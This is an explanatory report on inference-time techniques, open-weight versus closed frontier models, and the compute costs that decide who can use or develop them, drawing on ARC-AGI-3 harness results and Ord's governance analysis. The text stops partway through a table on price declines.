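# Open-weight models, frontier providers, and who can safely build new inference-time techniques

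## What are open weights and inference-time techniques?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. An inference-time technique is a method that improves a model's results after training, for example by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and keeping one. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the strongest models and keep them on machines they control. A much larger number of researchers, small firms and hobbyists work with open-weight models. A new inference-time technique might help either group, and it is not obvious which one it helps more.

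### Training, weights and inference

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes on a very large set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training produces a large file of weights,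 which make up the model together with the code that runs them.

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. Each step takes computation, which costs money, so the inference compute for a task grows with the amount of text the model writes, including text the user never sees.

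For most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by spending more on training. More recently, they have also made substantial gains with reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made these systems widely known in 2024 and 2025. Inference scaling is the general term for improving performance by using more inference compute on each task. Models still need training to make good use of the extra steps.

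### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The owner of a closed model keeps its weights private. Outsiders send the model text through a website or programming interface and receive text back, and the owner decides what else to reveal, block or record. Frontier providers are the companies that train the strongest closed models and sell access to them.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately or change its behaviour by training it further (fine-tuning). People without the hardware can pay a hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer cannot recall a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. The report also credits open weights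 with large research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources.

"Open source" means more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, a body that sets standards for open-source software, objects that weights alone leave out the training code and data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model or trace where a bias came from. A release candidate of its *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information", which includes a list of public training data and data obtainable from third parties. It does not require every raw file. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the organisation explains that some data cannot be shared and that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche.

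For inference-time techniques, the difference between open-weight and closed models matters more than the difference between open-weight and open-source models. Someone testing a new search method needs a model they can run and perhaps weights they can change, but usually doesn't need the training data. Evaluation is the exception, because without the data it is hard to tell whether a model solved a test problem or had been trained on it.

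Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer some of a closed model's ability to an open one. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it spreads existing abilities without directly advancing the frontier.

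### The families of technique

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of using extra inference compute by whether it goes into one unfinished answer, several finished answers, or several unfinished ones. Two other kinds of technique, scaffolds and training during use, do not fit neatly into these categories.

Longer reasoning puts the compute into a single answer. The model writes more intermediate steps before answering, either because its training or instructions encourage this or because software forces it to. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) briefly describes the s1 system, in which software can make the model continue when it tries to finish. A single line of reasoning is vulnerable to early mistakes because later steps build on earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a plain chain of thought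 has no mechanism for recovering from a wrong early step. Longer reasoning can at most add a chance that the model revises its own work.

Repeated attempts with selection avoid that dependence. The software gives the model the same problem many times and then chooses one of the finished answers. It may take the most common answer (majority voting), check each answer, for example with software tests, or have a model score them all and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-N).

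Search guided by a scoring model scores answers while they are still incomplete, extends the promising ones and drops the others. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces the idea to games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second and used hand-written rules to discard bad lines. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to score positions, and it reached superhuman play at Go while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Search is harder in language than in a board game because the possible continuations are much less constrained.

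A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow. It turns a model that only writes text into an agent that can browse, run programs and correct its own files. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the scaffold also manages context by selecting what to keep in view, what to summarise and what to fetch again later. It is hard to separate the effect of better organisation from the effect of using more computation. For example, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* examined a change in when OpenAI's coding agent Codex hands control back to an outside program, which then resumes the conversation. Such a change may alter how long the agent works, even with the same model and effort setting.

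Training on the problem at hand is the only family of inference-time techniques that changes the weights. The software trains the model during use, for instance on the worked examples that come with a puzzle or on the model's own attempts that passed a check, and the model then answers with the updated weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers this kind of adaptation and learning alongside the scaling methods above.

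Practical systems mix these methods. According to Hariri and colleagues, a common combination is to search over partial answers and then select among the finished ones. They conclude that a test score applies to the whole system of model, prompt, selection rule and budget, rather than to the model alone.

### A worked example: fifty attempts

Repeated attempts have the simplest mathematics. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

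1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on only 5% of attempts (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 40% with ten attempts and about 92% with fifty.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open-weight DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

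The gain is large but far smaller than the formula seems to predict. With p = 0.159, 250 attempts should almost always succeed. But 15.9% is an average over easy and hard problems, while the formula holds for one problem at a time. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems on a test and no chance on the rest. Its average on a single attempt is 5%, as in the example above, but fifty attempts raise it to about 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it past that. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the pattern on 128 mathematics problems. The results on each problem followed the formula, but the average improved much more slowly because a minority of problems had success rates so close to zero that they stayed unsolved through a great many attempts.

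For a user who has one problem and does not know its p, the same fact appears as a lack of independence between attempts. If the wording of the problem misleads the model once, it will probably do so again on most attempts, so the user learns less from the second failure than from the first. Sampling tokens with little randomness makes the attempts even more alike. *UpSkill* (2026) gives a correction that it describes as crude. If the successes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then k attempts are worth roughly k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. A correlation of only 0.1 reduces fifty attempts to the equivalent of eight or nine, and the 92% falls to about 35%. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) also uses an effective number of attempts, and finds that this description captures the same behaviour as the one based on easy and hard problems.

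Even if one of the fifty answers is right, someone or something still has to identify it. A proof checker can do this automatically for a formal proof, but for an ordinary mathematics question there may be nothing better than choosing the most common answer, which at p = 0.05 is quite likely to be wrong. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems using a small Llama model. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the answers picked by voting or a scoring model rose from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

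Automatic checks limit accuracy if they sometimes pass wrong answers. Let p be 0.05 again, and suppose a set of software tests accepts every correct program but also one wrong program in twenty. Only about half of the accepted programs are correct, and generating more doesn't change that proportion. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue more generally that an imperfect checker limits accuracy no matter how much compute is used. When they counted the harm from accepting wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

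With current models, the selection rule, which may be only a few lines of software around the model, can still determine whether extra computation helps or hurts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave 100 programming tasks to each of five low-cost models. With a single attempt per task, the models got 419 of the 500 results right. When the same model wrote three programs and then judged which to submit, the number fell to 376, largely because the judging stage often failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised it to 437. Choosing from the same saved programs by how many of the task's published examples each one passed raised it to 453.

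Tasks that act on the world add a difficulty that no selection rule removes, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot discard the attempt and try again. In their agent tests, Yang and colleagues therefore had the models draft several plans, pick one and carry it out once.

### What access each technique needs

Whether an outsider can use a technique or invent a better one depends on how much of the model they can access. The table lists four kinds of access. Every service offers at least text input and output. Token probabilities are the numbers the model computes before drawing each token, and they roughly measure its confidence.

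| Family | Text in and out | Token probabilities | Reasoning traces | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Enough if the service has an effort setting | Not needed | Needed to inspect or edit the reasoning | Needed to force the model to continue, unless the host allows it |
| Repeated attempts with selection | Enough for voting, tests or a judging model | Needed to rank answers by the model's own confidence | Useful to a judge that checks the working | Not needed |
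| Search guided by a scoring model | Enough if the model writes one visible step per request | Needed for most searches token by token | Needed to score the steps of the model's own reasoning | Useful for training the model and the scorer together |
| Scaffolds and context management | Enough | Not needed | Useful for finding out why an attempt failed | Not needed |
| Training on the problem at hand | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough | Needed, unless the owner sells a training service |

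Someone who runs an open-weight model has all four columns, while a customer of a closed service has the first and gets the others only if the owner allows it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes effort settings up to "xhigh", which is for very long tasks. Customers can therefore buy longer reasoning, but they don't control how it proceeds. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and notes that its hosted models do not offer this. In July 2025, Microsoft's guide to the OpenAI reasoning models on its cloud listed token probabilities as unsupported.

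Anyone can still use many of the techniques in the table. Voting, testing and scaffolding need only text, so customers can apply them to the strongest closed models. Having the weights matters for the last row and for finer kinds of control.

### Two rival claims

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that if performance comes from compute used while a model is running, access to the weights matters somewhat less and access to compute matters more. On that reasoning, the gains from inference-time techniques go mainly to the frontier providers, which have both the chips and the strongest models.

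The opposing claim is that these techniques are mostly ideas and software, which spread fast, and that anyone with the weights can try them all and build new ones without the owner's permission. If so, the wider community gains most. Some people with bad aims may also gain, since Ord himself grants that more models become good enough for someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

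## Why might the gains go mainly to frontier providers?

The argument that the gains will go mainly to frontier providers depends on four premises. First, large gains from inference-time techniques require a lot of compute, and the providers have the most chips. Second, the gains require a model that its developer trained to use the extra compute well. Third, they require access to things that providers keep private, such as a model's hidden reasoning. Fourth, the providers keep their best methods secret. One premise can hold where another fails. For example, a technique might need very little compute but still work only on a model trained for it.

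### Running costs and the value of free weights

Ord gives the fullest argument about compute, first published in February 2025 as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and revised that October. He starts from reports that companies were getting only modest practical gains from training models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because they were running short of good training text. If so, more of the growth in compute would go into inference. He cites estimates that ten times more inference on a task improves results about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The February version uses a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is equivalent to about five times more pre-training (10^0.7 ≈ 5), so a hundred times more inference would be equivalent to about 25 times more pre-training (10^1.4 ≈ 25). The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors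 of ten, and pushing past that point takes substantial research.

The consequences depend on whether the extra inference is used at deployment, to answer users' requests, or during training, when a company runs its model at length on many problems and then trains on the results. Ord analyses the two cases separately, and most of what he writes about open weights concerns deployment.

If each task takes a hundred times more computation, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks a day. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. With a hundred times more inference per task, they could run only tens of thousands. Ord argues that a new model would therefore affect the world less abruptly. The limit applies to frontier providers as much as to anyone else, but it also makes compute the scarce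 resource, which favours whoever has the most chips.

Free weights save a smaller share of the total cost when each task needs more inference. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per task to run, and its users have 100 million tasks. Getting the weights for free saves half of the $200 million total. If every task needs a hundred times more inference, running the model costs $10 billion, and free weights save about 1%. Ord therefore expects published and stolen weights to matter less, except to people who need only a few tasks done.

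This argument compares an open-weight model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training, so it doesn't show that a closed model is the better choice. If the closed model needs just as much inference, its customers pay for that too, along with the owner's profit. A frontier provider gains an advantage only if it has cheaper chips or a model that does more with each unit of compute. Ord later softened the claim. In February he wrote that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to their users, but in the October version their benefits and risks fall only "somewhat".

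Ord's conclusion about the industry is mixed as well. Companies that sell access to language models have so far had high fixed costs and low costs per customer, like software companies, which gives larger companies an advantage. In the example above, a company with a billion tasks spreads its training cost over more of them and pays $1.10 per task in total, while a rival with 100 million tasks pays $2. With a hundred times more inference per task, they pay $100.10 and $101, and the larger company's advantage almost disappears. Ord thinks this might let smaller companies compete. He also notes that training works best with all the chips in one place, whereas inference can be spread over many smaller data centres, so more companies could supply it. He is most confident in predicting inequality between users, because people with more money will be able to buy better answers. His analysis supports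 the claim that compute will matter more, which is weaker than the claim that frontier providers will gain most.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

Some of the largest gains of 2026 came with less computation, which fits poorly with the compute premise. These gains were on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple grid games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the model's, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

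ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 for OpenAI's newest model on the Semi-Private games, which are separate from the public ones. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

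| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

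The Provider Adapter scored higher and cost less at every effort setting. In the 167 cases where Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Because the ratio is squared, a model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would also score 63%, so the 37-point difference in the best scores does not mean that Astra failed a third of the games under the Standard harness.

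Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained how a harness can lower a model's score. The official harness then discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

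The model still matters a great deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The newer model added about 55 points, more than the change of harness did.

The premise that inference-time techniques need a lot of compute holds for only some of them. Search and repeated attempts work by using more compute, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. Better context management, however, can raise scores while lowering costs.

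### Could an outsider copy the gain?

A paying customer could easily copy the setup. ARC Prize, itself an outsider to OpenAI, got the 99.9% with features that OpenAI offers to developers, and its testing code is open source. The Next Web also describes the features as documented and available to any developer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are available to every customer.

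Developers can benefit from having the preserved reasoning carried forward, but because it is opaque, they cannot read it, edit it or learn from it how to build something better. They also depend on OpenAI to keep offering the feature.

Other outsiders have come close to a perfect score without relying on that feature, at least on the public games. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built at Duke University that adds every observation, action and outcome to a text file. The model can write short programs to search the file, so it doesn't need to keep the history in its context window. It might look up each action that changed the score, or replay the whole record to test a guess about the rules. The model's instructions are only about 30 lines long.

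Adding the log raised the same coding agent's score by an average of 18 percentage points across three closed models. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and a larger allowance of actions, the score reached 94.6%. Fox and colleagues also restricted the tools to see which mattered. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for text, 38.3% when it could also run Python programs, and 41.2% when it could also write and edit files. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary software, combined with the model's skill at programming.

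*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) also lets its agent write a program that simulates the game, check the program's predictions against the recorded frames, and use it to plan moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% and a similar agent by Sergey Rodionov at 99.0%, for a reported cost of $400. Both entries date from July 2026, before Astra's release.

Companies have reported similar scores with Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA reached 100% on the public games with an agent it first built to optimise chip software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an open-source harness that uses the Duke team's log. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model a verified score of 30.16%, and Strands Agents presents the difference between 30.16% and 99.95% as the value of a harness. NVIDIA is more cautious, and warns that its own result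 does not directly measure what its software contributed, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the evaluation also differed.

The two kinds of score also come from different games. ARC Prize measured the 30.16% on its Semi-Private set, while the outsiders reported their own results on public games that anyone can study when designing a harness. The public games also seem easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them with the official harness and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. A hand-built harness can fail completely on a new game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with such a harness on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Harnesses like the Duke team's contain no strategy for particular games and may transfer better, but the leaderboard has no verified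 ARC-AGI-3 scores that would show whether they do.

In the table above, Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none", which suggests that hidden reasoning may not be essential. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the improvement came from how the harness kept and shortened the conversation, which an outsider can imitate. This is an inference, because ARC Prize reports results only for the two features combined.

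Outsiders can thus get much of the benefit without access to a model's internals, although they would need it to study or change what happens inside. But the Duke team, NVIDIA and Strands Agents all got their best scores with closed models. When people improve a harness for a closed model, they give the model's provider a more useful product to sell.

### Does the model have to be trained for it?

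OpenAI attributes Sol's improvement partly to how it trains its models. During training, the models write private reasoning before they act, that reasoning stays in the conversation, and long conversations are summarised. The two settings recreated those conditions. A company that controls both the model and the harness can fit each to the other, whereas an outsider who rents the model can adjust only the harness. Fox and colleagues name joint training of model and harness as a direction for future work.

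The developer who does this training doesn't have to keep the weights private. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with several levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 12.4% at low effort and 60.4% at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles. Anyone who downloads the model gets this ability to use extra inference. They depend on Moonshot AI for the original training, but they can train the model further themselves.

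Fox and colleagues tested their harness on both kinds of model with NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent and a game can take more than 10,000 actions. Each agent played five games in a row with the same starting conditions, and the harness kept the log from one game to the next. Scores are based on how often human players who reach a given point go on to win. With the log, the average best score over the five games rose from 13.5% to 24.5% for GPT-5.6 and from 5.1% to 11.3% for Kimi K3.

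The technique roughly doubled the scores of both Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6, and the gap between them grew from 8.4 points to 13.2. Kimi K3 with the log still did worse on average than GPT-5.6 without it. The two models ran in different basic agents, and results varied a lot from run to run. Kimi K3's best run reached 37.9%, close to GPT-5.6's 40.8%. Still, the averages show how a technique that everyone can use might help everyone and leave the owners of the strongest models further ahead.

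A weaker model can also benefit from notes written by a stronger one. Agno, which makes software for building agents, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. GLM-5.2 then scored about 83% in a run that was still unfinished. This is weak evidence about learning in unfamiliar situations, since the notes already contained much of what a player is supposed to discover. But it does show that an open model can get some of the benefit of a closed one through plain text, with no change to its weights.

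### Secret methods and the next model

Secrecy is the hardest premise to test because secret methods leave no public record. A great deal of work is public, however. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, counts 90 papers and identifies their main theme as the refinement loop, in which software repeatedly revises a candidate solution in response to feedback. Some entrants built their loops around commercial models, so they could publish a working method without knowing how those models worked. But a competition with paper submissions attracts people who want to publish, so it is weak evidence of how much the providers keep secret.

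Open publication also helps the providers. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize expects the best ideas from outside harnesses to be built into the models, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which began as a way for users to phrase requests. A provider can read about the Duke team's log and train its next model to work well with such a log, but the team can't see the provider's work in comparable detail.

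Secrecy could matter most in Ord's other case, inference during training. A company first uses extra inference to get better results than its model normally produces (amplification). It then trains a new model to produce results of that quality without the extra inference (distillation), and it can repeat both steps with the new model. The stronger system the company copies is its own model with more compute, so the process can in principle push the frontier forward.

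DeepMind showed in 2017 that this works for Go, with a system called AlphaGo Zero. It began with a randomly initialised neural network that took in a board position and estimated a probability for each move and who would win. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, which led to better moves than the network chose alone. In each round, the system played 25,000 games against itself using this search. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to the choices made with search, and its estimates of the winner closer to the real results. The improved network guided the search in the next round. Ord calculates that there were about 1,160 rounds.

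After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It stopped improving after 40 days, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network was rated 3,055 without search, so distillation had put professional-level play into the weights.

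Search remained valuable even then. The network with search was rated 2,130 Elo points above the network alone. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000, although the formula is unreliable for such large differences. A company that succeeded with this method could sell the distilled model cheaply and keep the amplified version for its own use, including training the next model.

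It is much less clear whether the method works for language models. Most written work has no exact test of success like Go's rules for deciding who won. Ord warns that the process might stop producing improvements after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. He mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1, which would be one round at most. He wrote that, as of October 2025, labs had not been seen to use the full method successfully for language models, which he took as a reason for doubt.

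That judgement is now a year old, and the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 don't overturn it. They show amplification through better software, without repeatedly training new models on the amplified results. The full loop has been publicly demonstrated in Go, but these results don't demonstrate it for language models. The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that no company has managed it, since a provider could run the loop internally and release only the final model, or nothing at all. Ord points out that a company could make its leading model substantially more intelligent without anyone outside knowing.

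Anyone with an open-weight model could try the same loop, since it requires only running and training the model. But while a better harness can save computation, each round of this loop requires extra inference on a very large number of problems, followed by more training. Frontier providers would therefore have a direct advantage, because they have more chips.

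## What does it cost to run these techniques, and who can pay?

Running these techniques means paying for machines with enough memory to hold the model, and then for the text the model writes on each task. The second cost grows with the number of tasks, so the frontier providers' larger supply of chips matters more for serving millions of customers than for solving a researcher's one hard problem.

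### Holding a model in memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Moonshot AI's model card. They take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits normally reduces accuracy somewhat, but Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights throughout post-training, so the smaller version is the standard one. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells GPU computing, puts the published file at 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some parts of the model are stored at more than 4 bits per weight.

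One server can hold this if its GPUs have enough memory. AMD describes a setup with eight of its MI355X chips, which have about 2.5 terabytes in total, and Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, says eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips are also enough. Yotta Labs rules out eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total, because the weights alone would fill them. An 8-bit copy of K3 would need two of the AMD servers.

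The server also needs spare memory to store intermediate results for all the preceding text, so that the model doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. The memory needed grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users or attempts. According to Northflank, a cloud platform company, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a commercial service and has not published a minimum.

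Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $6 per GPU-hour, a server with eight GPUs costs $48 an hour. A five-hour experiment would cost $240, and a month of continuous use about $35,000. Many university groups could afford the experiment, but far fewer could rent the server all year.

Small models avoid this cost. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 4 gigabytes, 1/350 of what K3 needs, and fits on an ordinary laptop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) names two programs, Ollama and LM Studio, that run such compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

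### Paying for one hard task

Most users pay a provider or hosting company for each token and never rent a server. Suppose a user has a model make 64 attempts at a hard problem, and each attempt produces 100,000 output tokens, for a total of 6.4 million. The task costs about $27 at Mistral Large 4's list price of $4.18 per million output tokens, and $128 at Claude Opus 5.5's list price of $20 per million.

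Other models widen the price range. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $10 per million output tokens. Output prices for the models in *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million tokens in October 2026.

| Output price per million tokens | One task (6.4 million tokens) | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (cheapest model in *Same Context, Different Agents*) | $2.56 | $25,600 |
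| $4.18 (Mistral Large 4) | $27 | $268,000 |
| $10 (GPT-6 Sol) | $64 | $640,000 |
| $20 (Claude Opus 5.5) | $128 | $1.28 million |
| $50 (most expensive model in *Same Context, Different Agents*) | $320 | $3.2 million |

These sums count only output, which is reasonable for a short question with a long answer but not for an agent. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so most of its tokens are input. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed. GPT-6 Sol's input price, for example, drops from $2 to $0.20 per million tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. Output was 2.5% to 3.6% of the tokens but 50% to 54% of the cost. If the same proportions held for the 64 attempts, the $27 task would cost $50 or a little more. Using a model to choose among the attempts would add another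 $12.80 if it read all 6.4 million tokens at GPT-6 Sol's full input price.

The scaffold also affects the cost. *Same Context, Different Agents* compares ways of organising agents that work with data. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Compaction, which shortens the history, multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.8, although on ARC-AGI-3 OpenAI's models had cost less with a harness that used it. The choice of model mattered more than either technique. With the basic agent, a task cost $8.46 on GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much as the $0.055 it cost on a GLM model, though these figures don't measure the quality of the answers.

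AI systems can solve some open problems in mathematics on a budget of a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five systems on 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). The full budget was $20,400 for one system (68 × $300) and $102,000 for all five.

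OpenAI has reported an even lower cost for its own successes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its public prices, or $200 per problem. The estimate excludes any problems the model tried and failed to solve, and the work of turning the arguments into papers. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, published its budget and code partly because AI companies disclose so little about how they get such results.

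Many people can afford a few hundred dollars, including people with harmful aims. A user with no money to spend could instead run a model on a laptop and wait longer. At 20 tokens per second, the laptop would need 3.7 days to produce 6.4 million tokens, although a model small enough for a laptop may never solve the problem, however often it tries.

### Serving millions of tasks

If a large service ran the same technique on a million tasks a day, it would cost nearly $10 billion a year at $27 per task and about $47 billion at $128. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute for 2026 at approximately $50 billion. The comparison is loose because the per-task figures use list prices, which are higher than a provider's own costs. But OpenAI has around a billion users, so a million tasks a day would give each of them only one task every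 thousand days. Even the largest provider has to ration this much inference, most simply by charging for it.

Large services do have a lower cost per token. Most of Kimi K3 is divided into 896 blocks called experts. For each token, the model uses 16 of them, and about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters in total. At 4 bits per parameter, the chips have to read 52 gigabytes from memory to write one token for one user. If the chips process a thousand users' tokens together, those tokens need practically all of the experts, so the chips read the full 1.4 terabytes. But they read it once for all thousand tokens, which is 1.4 gigabytes per token, or about 1/37 as much as for a single user.

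A single user can get part of this saving by running repeated attempts at the same time. If 64 attempts run together and their tokens spread evenly over the experts, each step uses about two-thirds of the experts, and the chips read about 15 gigabytes per token. If a rented server costs $48 an hour and generates 50 tokens per second for each attempt, all 64 finish in 33 minutes for about $27. Running them one after another at 100 tokens per second takes nearly 18 hours and costs about $850. A single long line of reasoning can't be split into parts that run at the same time, so a lone user of a rented server pays more per token for longer reasoning than for repeated attempts run together.

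Developing a new technique costs more than running a single task but less than running a large service. To show that a selection rule works, a researcher needs to test several versions of it on hundreds of problems. At roughly $27 per problem, testing ten versions on 500 problems costs about $134,000 if each version needs new attempts. Reusing the same saved attempts for every version cuts this to about $13,000, but that isn't possible when the technique changes how the model writes its answers. Outsiders can therefore study selection more cheaply than search or training.

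### Falling prices and rising bills

Ord argues that inference costs will limit who benefits. Epoch AI replies that although users pay again for every task, the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden may be temporary. The strength of Ord's argument therefore depends on how fast the price falls. If a technique needs a hundred times more inference, as in Ord's example, and the price of the same result falls tenfold a year, the extra cost disappears in two years. If the price falls fivefold a year, that takes a little under three years, and if it falls by 40% a year, about nine.

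In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the price of achieving a fixed score fell on three benchmarks. They calculated what each model cost to run by multiplying its token price, collected from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, by the number of tokens it used. They counted tokens because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Their estimate of the rate used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

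| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
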